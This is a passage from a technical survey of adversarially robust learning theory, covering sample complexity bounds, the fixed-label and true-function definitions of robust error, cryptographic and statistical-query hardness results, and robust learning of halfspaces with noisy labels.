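No learner can improve on the rates v/e and v/e² in general, because the theorems cover every kind of perturbation set, including the set that contains only the original input. With that set, robust learning is ordinary learning, for which these rates are already necessary.

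The 2019 paper by Montasser and colleagues appeared at COLT, a peer-reviewed conference, but both 2026 papers are preprints. The realizable bound has two different proofs, which makes an error in it less likely. Only Hanneke and Shaeiri give a proof of the agnostic bound without extra logarithms.

### Why at most 60v held-out examples can fail

Hanneke and Shaeiri's short proof for the realizable setting applies to the version of their learner that runs robust minimization on every subset of the training data and takes the majority vote.

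Take m examples on which some classifier in the class makes no robust errors. Hold out each example in turn, train the learner on the other m − 1, and test the resulting vote on every allowed alteration of the held-out example. Let q be the number of held-out examples on which the vote makes a robust error. The claim is that q is at most 60v, however large m is.

Every failed example has a witness, which is a point in its perturbation set that the vote mislabels. We fix one witness for each failed example. The perturbation sets may be infinite, but the rest of the proof uses only these q points.

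Robust minimization gives a classifier for each of the 2^m subsets of the full sample. For each failed example, half of the subsets omit it, and their classifiers are exactly the voters in the test where it failed. At least half of those voters were wrong at the witness. So for each witness, at least a quarter of all 2^m subsets give a classifier that is wrong there.

The classifier from a random subset is therefore wrong, on average, at a quarter or more of the witnesses. So at least one subset in 16 must give a classifier that is wrong at a fifth or more of the witnesses. If fewer did, the average would be below 1/16 + (15/16)(1/5) = 1/4.

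The VC dimension v limits how varied these errors can be. Let M be the number of patterns of right and wrong answers that the class can produce on the q witnesses. By Sauer's lemma, M is at most (2.72q/v)^v when q is at least v. At least 2^m/16 subsets give a pattern with q/5 or more errors, so some such pattern must come from at least 2^m/(16M) subsets.

A classifier trained by robust minimization makes no robust errors on its training examples. If a subset contains a failed example, the classifier trained on that subset is therefore right on every allowed alteration of the example, including the witness. So a subset can produce the pattern only if it omits every example whose witness the pattern gets wrong. There are at least q/5 such examples, so at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets omit all of them.

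Combining the two counts gives 2^m/(16M) ≤ 2^(m − q/5), and therefore

2^(q/5) ≤ 16 · (2.72q/v)^v

The left side grows exponentially with q, but the right side only as a power of q, so q cannot be large. For v = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction occurs for every larger v and every q above 60v.

This bound on held-out examples also applies to fresh ones. A fresh example and m training examples form a random sample of m + 1, in which each example is equally likely to be the fresh one. The average robust error after m training examples is therefore at most 60v/(m + 1). With v = 10, 60,000 training examples reduce this bound to 1%. The factor of 60 comes from the simple counting and probably overstates how many examples the learner needs.

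A guarantee that holds on average still allows an occasional bad result. To make success likely on any single run, the learner forms a separate vote from the first t examples for each t between m/4 and m − 1, then takes a majority of these votes.

The agnostic setting needs a different argument, because training on an example no longer ensures the right answer at its witness. Hanneke and Shaeiri compare a classifier's errors on the examples in its subset with its errors on those left out, and use the VC dimension to bound the difference. Their learner also replaces the simple majority with a threshold chosen from the data. It uses the first two thirds of the data to score each input by the average share of voters that answer "1", and the last third to choose the score above which it answers "1".

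### How this fits with the Gaussian clouds

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robustness requires more data, but Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that it does not. Both results can be correct because Schmidt and colleagues count the examples needed for one particular kind of distribution, while Hanneke and Shaeiri count those needed for the worst possible distribution for a class.

The VC dimension of linear classifiers in d dimensions is about d, so even ordinary learning takes about d/e examples in the worst case to reach error e. The two Gaussian clouds are far from the worst case. Learning them takes one example without an adversary and roughly √d with one, which is still well below d.

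Bubeck and colleagues had already noticed in 2018 that the Gaussian result leaves this much room. If each coordinate of the centre is +1 or −1, there are 2^d possible centres. The logarithm of 2^d is proportional to d, so the finite-list argument shows that a number of examples proportional to d is enough to find a robust classifier.

The 2026 bounds therefore don't imply that the extra pictures in the CIFAR-10 experiments were unnecessary. Those experiments trained single networks, while the new guarantees apply to votes among many exact robust minimizers. A network with millions of parameters also typically has a VC dimension in the millions, so with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, a bound of order v/m gives no information. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether a similar vote among adversarially trained networks reduces overfitting, but they leave the experiment to others.

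For some combinations of class and perturbation set, robust learning needs far fewer than v/e examples. Montasser and colleagues give an extreme case in which the class contains every classifier on an infinite set of inputs, so its VC dimension is infinite, and the adversary may replace any input with any other. Only a classifier that gives every input the same label can then be robust, and in the realizable setting one example is enough to identify that label. Finding an exact formula for the number of examples needed for a given class and perturbation set is still an open problem.

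### The number of training runs

The remaining barrier is computational. Montasser proves that a learner that uses robust minimization as a black box may need to run it v* times, however many examples it has. Such a learner can choose the examples for each run and combine the resulting classifiers in any way, but it has no other information about the class.

The smallest case has v = 1 and v* = 3. The class contains a very large number of classifiers, and at most one of them is wrong at any allowed alteration. One of them, the target, is never wrong. The class is so large that many candidates remain consistent with the training examples, and a few runs of robust minimization are very unlikely to return the target. Suppose the learner makes two runs and receives classifiers f and g. The construction contains pairs of altered inputs like these:

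| Altered input | Correct label | Answer of f | Answer of g | Answer of every other classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | + | − | + | + |
| Second | − | − | + | − |

The two inputs have opposite correct labels, but f gives the same answer on both, and so does g, so no combination of f and g can tell them apart. The inputs themselves contain no useful clue either, because the construction assigns their roles at random, so the learner can do no better than guess on such pairs.

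A third classifier solves the problem. At most one of the three is wrong at any altered input, so their majority is always right.

For larger v, an altered input can defeat up to 2^v − 1 classifiers at once. If the learner has at most twice that many, the adversary can find inputs where half of them are wrong, so the vote has no correct majority. One more classifier guarantees a correct majority, which brings the total to 2^(v+1) − 1 runs. For v = 10, each input can defeat up to 1,023 classifiers, and the learner needs 2,047 runs.

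By Montasser's theorem, for any v and any number of examples, there is a class with v* = 2^(v+1) − 1 on which a learner with fewer than v* runs has robust error above 20% with probability at least 1/3. Bagging succeeds with a number of runs proportional to v*, so this lower bound is tight up to a constant factor. In ordinary learning, a vote of only three classifiers trained in the usual way achieves the optimal rate.

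This lower bound, like the sample bounds, describes the worst case. For linear classifiers v* equals v, and for networks of simple threshold units v* is at most polynomial in v. A method designed for a particular class might also need fewer runs than a black-box learner. The runs in bagging are independent and can be done in parallel, whereas the rounds of boosting must be done in sequence.

A learner without access to robust minimization can call an ordinary learning algorithm instead. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro show in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* how to do this with a number of calls that grows with the logarithm of k, the number of allowed alterations per example. They also prove that this dependence is unavoidable. For CIFAR-10 pictures with changes of up to 8 levels, that logarithm is the 8,700 computed above.

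The number of runs also doesn't account for how long each run takes. In the realizable setting, Montasser's learner is efficient if robust minimization is efficient for the class and v* is not too large. But each run requires finding a classifier that is correct on every allowed alteration of every training example, and for some tasks this may be infeasible even when such a classifier exists.

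## When the right answer changes with the altered input

All the sample bounds in the last two sections assume that an altered input keeps its original label. This is reasonable for a faint change to a picture of an elephant, but less so for a handwritten three, which a couple of pen strokes can turn into an eight.

The alternative is to assume a true function c that gives the right answer to every input, altered or not, and to compare the classifier with c at the altered input itself:

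true-function robust error = Pr[ h(x′) ≠ c(x′) for some x′ in U(x) ]

true-function robust error = Pr[ h(x′) ≠ c(x′) for some x′ in U(x) ]

### The two definitions on two bits

Suppose every input consists of two bits. Half of the inputs are 00, half are 11, and the true function returns the first bit. The adversary may flip one bit, so it can turn either input into 01 or 10.

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Fixed-label robust error | True-function robust error |
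|---|---|---|---|
| Return the first bit | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Return the second bit | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always answer 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The true function, in the first row, has a fixed-label robust error of 100% because flipping the first bit changes its answer. No classifier can get below 50% under this definition, since 00 and 11 have different labels and both can become 01. A constant classifier reaches 50%, so it is optimal even though it ignores the input. Under the true-function definition, the true function has 0% error and the constant classifier has 100%.

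The true-function robust error can also be the larger of the two. If every input were 00, a classifier that always answers 0 would have a fixed-label robust error of zero and a true-function robust error of 100%.

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) compares the two definitions and uses the second for its own results. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) gives further cases where a constant rule has a lower fixed-label robust error than the true rule. In one case, the true rule answers "yes" only when three particular bits are all 1, all inputs are equally likely, and the adversary can flip one bit. The true rule then has a fixed-label robust error of 50%, while always answering "no" has an error of only 12.5%.

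The true-function definition also suits imitation learning, where a model trained on a driver's records should do what the driver would do in the current scene. When a traffic light turns from red to green, few pixels change, but the driver would go. A model that keeps braking has made an error, yet the fixed-label definition counts it as correct.

This standard assumes that the demonstrator has a definite answer for every altered input, even one that could never occur. Gourdeau questions this assumption for data where one feature is an exact copy of another, as in the two-bit example. An input where the two copies differ may be meaningless, and testing a learner on it may be unfair.

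### One flipped bit is enough

Under the true-function definition, a learner can be tested on inputs whose correct labels its training examples may not determine. In the two-bit example, every training example is either 00 with label 0 or 11 with label 1. Any number of these examples will fit both "return the first bit" and "return the second bit". The two rules give different labels at 01, so the learner's answer there is wrong under one of them. If that rule is the true one, the robust error is 100%, because the adversary can reach 01 from both 00 and 11.

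Gourdeau and colleagues prove that the same problem affects every nontrivial class of classifiers on d bits. A class is trivial if it contains only one function, or two that disagree on every input. For any other class, there are distributions on which no learner succeeds with polynomially many examples, even if the adversary can flip only one bit.

The proof starts with two functions in the class that agree on some input and disagree on another. If we flip bits one at a time to turn the first input into the second, some flip must take us from an input z where the functions agree to an input where they disagree. If nearly all the probability is on z, the training examples almost never reveal which function is true, but the adversary can reach the disagreement from almost every fresh input.

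Putting all the probability on z would defeat the learner however many examples it saw, but one could object that the altered inputs never occur naturally. Gourdeau and colleagues avoid this objection by giving every input some probability. Each bit that matters to either function has only a tiny probability of differing from z. If 100 bits matter and each differs from z one time in a billion, a million training examples have about a 90% chance of all matching z on those bits.

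### Why the fixed-label rates still hold

The optimal rates of Hanneke and Shaeiri hold for every distribution and every kind of perturbation set. They are consistent with this theorem because they apply when the label is fixed, so that one labelled input gives the right answer for its whole perturbation set. The learner can then test any classifier on every alteration of every training example, which robust empirical risk minimization requires.

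Under the true-function definition, the learner knows the right answer only at the training inputs themselves, so it can't count a classifier's robust errors on the training data. If it could, the finite-list argument would show that about 530 examples are enough for a robust error of 1% when there are two candidates and one is perfect. Without that count, no number of examples separates the two rules in the two-bit example.

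The fixed-label theorems still apply to the two-bit data, but only their agnostic guarantee is relevant, because no classifier has zero fixed-label robust error there. If the class contains only the two one-bit rules, both have an error of 100% and the guarantee is vacuous. If the class also contains the constant answers, the learner can get close to 50%, but it does so by choosing a classifier that differs from the true function.

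### Conjunctions when all inputs are equally likely

The single-flip theorem relies on very lopsided distributions, so Gourdeau and colleagues also studied the uniform distribution, in which all 2^d inputs are equally likely. They used monotone conjunctions, one of the simplest classes in learning theory. A monotone conjunction outputs "yes" when every bit in a chosen set is 1, and "no" otherwise. Ordinary learning of this class requires a number of examples roughly proportional to d.

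Suppose two such conjunctions each depend on a separate set of 20 bits, and an adversary can flip 10 bits. Each conjunction outputs "yes" on about one in a million random inputs. With 100,000 training examples, there is an 83% chance that both output "no" on every example, in which case the learner can't tell which one is correct.

About 59% of random inputs already have at least 10 of the second conjunction's 20 bits set to 1, so the adversary can set the rest with at most 10 flips. The second conjunction is then true, while the first, whose bits haven't changed, is almost always still false. Whatever label the learner's classifier gives the altered input is wrong under one of the two conjunctions, so its robust error, averaged over the two possible targets, is at least 29%.

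In general, two conjunctions of 2r bits each are hard to tell apart until the number of examples approaches 2^(2r). This number is still polynomial, at d², when r is log₂ d, but exceeds every polynomial when r grows faster than log d. Gourdeau shows that 2^(κr) examples are too few for any κ below 2, once r is large enough. For κ = 1, r = 2 is large enough, so with 1,000 bits and 32 flips a learner needs more than four billion examples.

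An adversary who can flip only on the order of log d bits is manageable. The standard learner starts by requiring all d bits to be 1, then drops any bit that is 0 in a "yes" example. It never drops a bit that the true conjunction requires. There are two cases:

- If the true conjunction has few bits, "yes" examples are common enough for the learner to identify it exactly. An exact copy of the true function has no robust error, whatever the adversary does.
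- If the true conjunction has many bits, a typical input has far too many zeros among them for the adversary to fix. The true answer is then "no" throughout the perturbation set. The learner's classifier requires at least the same bits, so it also answers "no".

The proof holds for the uniform distribution and for any other distribution in which flipping one bit changes an input's probability by at most a constant factor.

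The number of flips a learner can tolerate varies greatly between classes. Parities, which indicate whether a chosen set of input bits contains an odd number of 1s, are the extreme case. The true parity has a fixed-label robust error of 100% when a single flip is allowed. But Gourdeau shows that a learner can identify parities exactly from polynomially many examples under the same kind of distribution, so it can tolerate any number of flips under the true-function definition. For linear classifiers, which include conjunctions, the limit is at most of order log d, and it is an open question whether a learner can tolerate that many.

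### Queries near the training points

If robust learning is hard because training examples don't show the true function's answers at nearby inputs, a natural remedy is to let the learner ask for them. In *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) studied two kinds of query.

A label query returns the true label of one chosen point near a training example. In the two-bit example, a single query at 01 shows which bit matters. But label queries hardly help with general conjunctions, which can require some bits to be 1 and others to be 0. A given set of 20 bits has about a million such conjunctions, each satisfied by a single pattern, so each "no" eliminates only one of them. Under the uniform distribution, 2^r random examples plus 2^(r−1) label queries are not enough, even if the queries can be at any distance from the training points. The limit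 therefore stays at order log d flips. This proof doesn't cover monotone conjunctions, because each set of bits has only one, and the question is still open for them.

An equivalence query is more powerful. The learner submits a classifier and a training input. The reply either confirms that the classifier matches the true function everywhere within a certain distance of that input, or gives a counterexample.

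The learner must be able to query inputs at least as far from the training inputs as the adversary can move them. Suppose every training input is all zeros, the adversary can flip three bits, and the learner can query only inputs within two flips. One candidate function requires the first three bits to be 1, and the other requires the first four. Both output "no" on every input the learner can query, so no query can distinguish them. But if the adversary sets the first three bits to 1, the first function outputs "yes" and the second outputs "no".

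When the two distances are equal, the learner can perform robust empirical risk minimization, and distribution-free learning becomes possible again. For conjunctions, the learner starts with a rule that requires every bit to be both 0 and 1, so it always answers "no". Every counterexample is an input whose true answer is "yes", and the learner drops each requirement that this input violates. Each counterexample removes at least one of the 2d requirements, so there are at most 2d counterexamples. A training example that has passed still passes after more requirements are dropped, so the learner needs to confirm each one only once.

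With 1,000 bits, a target error of 1% and 99% confidence, the finite-list argument shows that about 110,000 examples are enough, and the learner makes at most about 112,000 queries. These bounds hold for every distribution and any number of flips, including 32 flips, for which a learner without queries needs more than four billion examples.

Linear classifiers cost more, as these bounds show (leaving out constants and the term for confidence):

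| Class | Random examples | Equivalence queries |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | d/e | d/e |
| Linear classifiers on bits, with whole-number weights of total size at most W | (d + min(d, W)·log(d + W))/e | number of examples × W² log d |
| Linear classifiers on real numbers, for altered inputs of length at most B | d³/e | number of examples × B²/τ² |

The number of queries grows because correcting a linear classifier can make it fail on training examples it had already passed, so the learner may have to recheck all of them after each correction. The result in the last row also requires a limit τ on the adversary's precision. A counterexample counts only if the classifier and the true function disagree everywhere within τ of it. Without this limit, the adversary could keep finding counterexamples ever closer to the boundary, and the number of queries would be unbounded.

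Gourdeau and colleagues compare equivalence queries to the attacks used in adversarial training. In the image experiments, those attacks could reuse the old label, but here someone has to know the true answer at the altered input. An imitator can put label queries directly to its demonstrator, provided the altered input makes sense to the demonstrator. Baum and Lang found in 1992 that handwritten characters generated as queries by a learning algorithm often looked meaningless to the people asked to label them. Equivalence queries are harder for the demonstrator to confirm. With 1,000 bits and 10 flips, one perturbation set contains more than 10²³ inputs, far too many to check one by one.

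## Robust classifiers that exist but cannot be found efficiently

In the last section, learners failed because their examples didn't determine the right answers. In this section, an altered input again keeps its original label, and a modest number of examples is enough to determine a robust classifier, but finding one takes too long.

Nobody knows how to prove outright that the search for a robust classifier has no fast algorithm. Researchers either limit the learner to a certain kind of algorithm and prove that every algorithm of that kind is slow, or assume that some well-studied problem is hard and show that a fast robust learner would solve it. Both approaches have produced tasks that are trivial to learn in the ordinary sense but infeasible to learn robustly.

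### Learning from averages alone

Bubeck and colleagues took the first approach in 2018, using Kearns's statistical query model. In this model, the learner chooses a function that gives every input a number between 0 and 1, and receives the function's average over each class, with an error of up to τ. It never sees individual examples. For instance, the learner can query what fraction of each class has a positive third coordinate.

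Many standard methods fit the statistical query model. Gradient descent, for example, only needs the average gradient of the loss at each step. A learner can answer T such queries to precision τ from about T/τ² examples, so 1,000 queries with a precision of 0.01 require about ten million examples.

Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task in d dimensions with three properties:

- A linear classifier that reads one coordinate makes no ordinary errors, and a learner can find it quickly.
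- About d examples determine a classifier that withstands changes of any chosen constant length. The inputs themselves have length about √d.
- A statistical query learner needs exponentially many queries to withstand even tiny changes.

The third property holds even if the error in each answer is exponentially small. No sample of practical size gives such precise averages, so the learner in the theorem has better information than a real one would.

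### Two classes hidden in a few directions

The construction starts with distributions on a line that have the same low moments as a standard Gaussian, where the moments are the averages of x, x², x³ and so on. Here are two small examples:

| Average of | Standard Gaussian | −1 or 1, equally likely | 0 with probability 2/3, −√3 or √3 with probability 1/6 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
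| x² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x³ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x⁴ | 3 | 1 | 3 |

A learner who measures only the first three moments cannot tell these two distributions apart. But every value of one is at least √3 − 1 (about 0.73) away from every value of the other, so a single value is enough to identify its distribution, even after it is changed by 0.3. The actual construction uses larger versions with m matching moments and adds a little Gaussian noise to each point. The gap between the two sets of values is then about 1/√m.

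The next step is to choose k perpendicular directions at random in the d-dimensional space. Along each, inputs from one class follow the first distribution and inputs from the other class follow the second. In every other direction, both classes are standard Gaussian. Together, the gaps in the k directions separate the classes by a distance of about √(k/m). Anyone who knows the directions can measure an input along them and classify it robustly.

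A learner who doesn't know the directions has to search for them. If only three moments matched, the averages of all fourth-degree products of coordinates, of which there are only about d⁴/24, would reveal the directions. The construction therefore lets m, the number of matching moments, grow as a small power of d. The answer to any single query then differs noticeably from the plain Gaussian answer for only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of directions. There are exponentially many possible sets, so finding the right one takes exponentially many queries. The logarithm of the number of sets is at most proportional to d, however, so by the finite-list argument about d examples are enough for a learner with unlimited time.

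So far the task is hard even without an adversary. The last step adds one coordinate to each input, equal to 0 for the first class and a small number ρ for the second, which makes ordinary learning trivial. An adversary who can change inputs by more than ρ can erase this difference, so the learner must again search for the hidden directions.

The model leaves out some real algorithms, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers. Bubeck and colleagues believe their task is hard for these too, though they cannot prove it. They point out that the only known problems where a fast algorithm beats an exponential lower bound of this kind involve linear equations over finite fields, such as equations about whether sums of bits are odd or even, while their task uses real numbers.

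### A secret that works only on intact inputs

Later in 2018, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues) dropped the restriction to statistical queries and relied on cryptography. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient observer can tell from a truly random one, so no efficient predictor can guess its next bit noticeably better than chance. In the paper's classification task, one class consists of the generator's outputs and the other of random strings, and each input also includes a bit that gives its label.

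Bubeck, Lee and colleagues use a generator with a trapdoor, a secret that makes its outputs recognizable. The secret is a pair of large primes whose product is public. They concluded that someone who knows the primes can classify efficiently even after an adversary alters a constant fraction of the bits.

Degwekar and colleagues dispute this because the trapdoor works only on intact outputs. If the adversary flips some bits, the classifier has to try every way of flipping them back. For a string of 1,000 bits, this takes about 167 million attempts for up to three flips and more than 10²³ for ten. The classifier is therefore efficient only when the number of altered bits is constant. Whether any efficient classifier can do better on this task seems to depend on long-standing open questions in number theory.

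### A label, a code and a keyed bit

Degwekar and colleagues avoid the problem with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that a decoder can recover it after some bits change. Their construction assumes only that one-way functions exist, which is enough to build the pseudorandom functions it uses.

Let F be a pseudorandom function with a secret key that turns a string x into a single bit. To make an example, toss a coin for the class and choose x at random. The inputs are

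class 0: 0, Encode(x, F(x))

class 1: 1, Encode(x, 1 − F(x))

The first bit is the unencoded label. The rest encodes x together with a bit c, which equals F(x) in class 0 and 1 − F(x) in class 1.

For a toy version, let x have two bits and let the code repeat each message bit five times. Suppose the key gives F(10) = 0, and the adversary may flip any two of the 16 bits. An input from class 1 with x = 10 might change like this:

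| | Label bit | First bit of x | Second bit of x | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 1 | 11111 | 00000 | 11111 |
| After two flips | 0 | 11111 | 00000 | 10111 |
| Majority of each block | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Someone with the key ignores the label bit and decodes x = 10 and c = 1. Since F(10) = 0 differs from c, the input belongs to class 1. This works for every choice of two flips, because the adversary needs three flips to change the majority of a block.

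Without an adversary, a learner only has to read the first bit. Suppose the adversary always sets that bit to 0, which takes at most one flip. The learner can still decode x and c, because the code is public, but it needs F(x) to interpret them. Each training example gives the value of F at one x. The toy version has only four possible values of x, so the learner soon knows the whole function.

If x has 128 bits, there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so even a billion training examples will almost certainly not include the x of a fresh input. The learner then has to predict a pseudorandom function F at a new point. If it could do this better than chance, an attacker could use it to break F. The attacker would turn known values of F into training examples, encode a new x with a random bit c, put a 0 in front, and run the learned classifier on the result. Class 0 would predict that F(x)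 = c, and class 1 would predict that F(x) ≠ c. Since no efficient observer can predict F better than chance, every efficient learner is right only about half the time.

A learner with enough time to test every key would not need many examples. If the key also has 128 bits, there are 2¹²⁸ candidate classifiers, one for each key. By the finite-list argument, about 9,300 examples are then enough for such a learner to reach a robust error of 1% with 99% confidence.

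The repetition code is useful only as an illustration, because three flips in the block for c are enough to reverse the class, however long the message is. Degwekar and colleagues use a better code that tolerates changes to an eighth of its bits, or 1,000 out of 8,000. The robust classifier therefore withstands an adversary who can change that many bits, but every efficient learner fails against an adversary who changes only the first bit.

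### When the learner can generate its own examples

Without the label bit, even ordinary learning would be infeasible in this task. Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge that the hardness comes from the pseudorandom function, not from the alterations. In a second construction, the learner can learn everything about the unaltered data and still fail once the adversary adds noise.

The inputs are strings of 8n bits. Class 0 contains all strings that pass 2n parity checks, each of which requires a certain set of bits to contain an even number of 1s. Class 1 contains the same strings with every bit flipped. A learner can use Gaussian elimination on slightly more than 6n examples of class 0 to work out which strings pass. It can then classify unaltered inputs perfectly and generate any number of new examples of both classes.

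To make a robust classifier possible, the task's designer also builds in n short checks, each on an odd number of bits, about √n/3. If n is a million, each short check covers 331 of the eight million bits. Every short check is even in class 0 and odd in class 1, because reversing an odd number of bits changes the parity. The design also ensures, except in extremely rare cases, that no bit appears in more than 331 short checks. An adversary who flips 1,000 bits can therefore spoil at most 331,000 of the million checks, so a majority vote still gives the right class.

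The learner doesn't know which checks are short. It can combine the checks it has found into new ones, but a typical combination involves about half of the bits. If the adversary flips 331 random bits, such a check is about equally likely to come out odd or even, whatever the class. Finding the short checks, or classifying the noisy strings in any other way, would mean solving a problem called learning parity with noise. Cryptographers assume that no efficient algorithm can distinguish a completely random string from a member of a random code of this kind with a small fraction of its bits flipped at random.

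This is a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions. The efficient classifier is also less robust than the one in the first construction, since it withstands about √n bit flips, while an inefficient classifier could withstand flips to a constant fraction of the bits. But the result is relevant to the experiments in which extra generated images improved robustness on CIFAR-10. In the constructed task, a perfect generator of fresh examples doesn't help, because the learner already has one.

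### Tasks with no efficient robust classifier

In both constructions, anyone who knows the secret can classify quickly. Degwekar and colleagues also construct tasks where no such secret exists, so the robust classifier is slow to run as well as hard to find.

A variant of this construction replaces the keyed function F with a function g that no efficient algorithm can compute noticeably better than chance. This requires no cryptographic assumption. Almost any function chosen at random has this property, because there are far more functions than short, fast programs. The label bit again makes ordinary classification trivial. With unlimited time, a classifier can decode the input and compute g, even if an adversary changes an eighth of the code. But once the adversary erases the label bit, no efficient classifier can do noticeably better than chance.

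A drawback is that producing the data also requires computing g. A variation avoids this by using a one-way function f that never maps two strings to the same output, and a bit b(z) that is easy to compute from z but infeasible to guess from f(z). The data generator chooses z first, then computes f(z) and b(z), while a classifier sees only f(z) and has to predict b(z) from it.

Degwekar and colleagues assume that no short secret helps to decode a random code when a constant fraction of the bits are flipped, even if the secret took unlimited time to compute. Under this assumption, no efficient classifier for another task, based on parity checks, is robust to an adversary who can flip that many bits. The amount of noise the adversary can add may therefore determine whether a robust classifier is hard to find or too slow to use.

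### Would a natural task hide a cipher?

Classifying encrypted strings with the label written in front has no practical use. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020) call these tasks artificial in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*. Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question is whether a similar result holds for natural distributions, though they add that there is no agreement on what a natural distribution of images looks like.

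Degwekar and colleagues offer a partial answer with a converse theorem. It assumes that some classifier correctly labels every allowed alteration of at least 90% of inputs, and that a single efficient adversary can alter inputs so that no efficiently learned classifier is right more than 60% of the time. Under these assumptions, one-way functions exist.

In the proof, the adversary alters random inputs from class 0 to produce one distribution and random inputs from class 1 to produce another. The robust classifier outputs "1" on at most 10% of the first and at least 90% of the second, so the two distributions are very different. But no efficient algorithm can tell them apart well, because such an algorithm would be a successful learner. By a standard result in cryptography, an efficient process that generates two such distributions yields a one-way function.

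Some tasks also yield a form of public-key encryption, which lets people send secret messages without first agreeing on a key. If a learner can generate fresh examples, as it can with the parity checks, anyone can encrypt a bit by generating an example of the corresponding class and applying the adversary's alteration. The owner of the robust classifier decrypts the bit by classifying the altered example.

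Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if classifying photographs contained a cryptosystem. They suggest that when a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient algorithm for finding it probably exists but hasn't been discovered. This is a judgement about natural tasks, not part of the theorem. Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, so the theorem's conclusion doesn't rule out hard natural tasks. It makes them seem unlikely only to someone who doubts that cryptosystems arise by accident.

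The theorem also requires the adversary to be constructive, meaning that an efficient algorithm finds the alterations, and universal, meaning that the same adversary defeats every efficient learner without seeing the classifier. The first condition is mild, since alterations that nobody can find do little harm. The adversaries in the constructions above meet both conditions, but the usual attacks on image networks are not universal, because they search for the weak points of one particular network.

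Degwekar and colleagues don't know whether hardness against such tailored attacks also implies one-way functions. They show that for any time limit, there is a single adversary that defeats every classifier that runs within that limit. But this adversary may need more time than the classifiers it defeats, whereas a one-way function has to be easier to compute than to invert. Image classification could therefore be hard to learn robustly without giving us a way to build a cipher.

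### Linear classifiers with correct labels

Robust linear classifiers can be found efficiently as long as the labels are correct. Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020) prove this for a wide range of perturbation sets in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*.

For each allowed alteration of each training example, the weighted sum of the altered input's coordinates must have the right sign. There may be infinitely many of these conditions, but each is linear in the weights, so the solutions form a convex set. The ellipsoid method can find a point in such a set if it can efficiently find a violated condition whenever its current guess is wrong.

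In this case, a violated condition is a successful attack. If the adversary can change each coordinate by up to r, the best attack is the same as in the Gaussian task and takes almost no time to compute. The same approach works for shifts or rotations of images, as long as an efficient algorithm can test whether a point is in the perturbation set or its convex hull and find a separating hyperplane if it isn't.

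Linear classifiers also avoid the sample-complexity problem of the class with VC dimension 1 on which every proper learner fails. If the perturbation sets are copies of one symmetric convex shape, the VC dimension of the robust errors of linear classifiers in d dimensions is at most d + 1, the same as for ordinary errors. Robust learning then requires only a single classifier that minimizes robust error on the training sample, rather than a vote among several.

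A small change to the class removes this efficiency. If the classifier predicts the sign of a quadratic expression in the coordinates, ordinary learning is still efficient when some such classifier makes no errors. But Montasser, Goel and colleagues report that earlier work showed robust learning is intractable when the attacker can change every coordinate, under a standard assumption similar to P ≠ NP. Diakonikolas and colleagues describe that result as a barrier for proper learners. Even checking one input can be hard, because the attacker has to minimize a quadratic expression over a cube. People might use these classifiers in practice, unlike the ones built from encrypted strings, but the result only shows that some data sets are hard.

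### Linear classifiers with wrong labels

Real training data contain wrong labels, and how hard robust learning is depends on how those errors arise. In this table, c is a constant that can differ from row to row. Inputs in the third and fourth rows have size at most 1, and the last row omits logarithmic factors in the exponent.

| Wrong labels | Inputs | Time for robust learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any distribution | Polynomial |
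| Each label flips at random | Any distribution | Polynomial |
| Arbitrary | Any distribution, adversary limited by Euclidean distance | 2^(c/r²) times a polynomial |
| Arbitrary | Any distribution, adversary changes each coordinate by up to r | d^(c/r²) times a polynomial in 1/e |
| Arbitrary | Gaussian | d^(c/e²) |

Random noise, where each label flips independently with the same probability η < 1/2, is the mild case. Montasser, Goel and colleagues give an efficient learner whose robust error, measured against the noisy labels, is at most η + e. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), its running time is polynomial in 1/(1 − 2η) and the usual quantities. The factor 1/(1 − 2η) is 1.25 when 10% of labels are wrong and 50 when 49% are.

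Arbitrary wrong labels are much harder to handle. Learning a linear classifier from such labels is intractable in the worst case, even without an adversary and even if the learner only has to do slightly better than random guessing. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore relax the goal. The learner's classifier has to withstand changes slightly smaller than those the classifier it is compared with must withstand, say 0.9r instead of r. Its error may also be slightly higher than the best possible error, for example 1.1 times as high.

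Their algorithm uses the fact that a linear classifier withstands changes of length r exactly when the input is on the correct side of the boundary and more than r away from it. If some linear classifier achieves this on every example, a simple online learner, which sees one example at a time and adjusts after each mistake, makes at most M mistakes before it succeeds, where M is about 1/r² when the adversary is limited by Euclidean distance.

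Wrong labels would mislead the online learner, so the algorithm guesses which examples are labeled correctly. It repeatedly picks a random example that the current classifier gets wrong and gives it to the learner. As long as the current classifier makes over 1.1 times as many errors as the best one, the best classifier gets at least one in 11 of these examples right. If the best classifier is right on M picks in a row, the learner has made all the mistakes it can, so its classifier makes at most 1.1 times as many errors as the best one. The algorithm starts over until a run succeeds.

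If r = 0.5, M is about 4, and at least one run in 14,641 is lucky. If r = 0.1, M is about 100, and the proof guarantees only about one lucky run in 10¹⁰⁴. These figures ignore constants, but they show how the running time grows as r shrinks.

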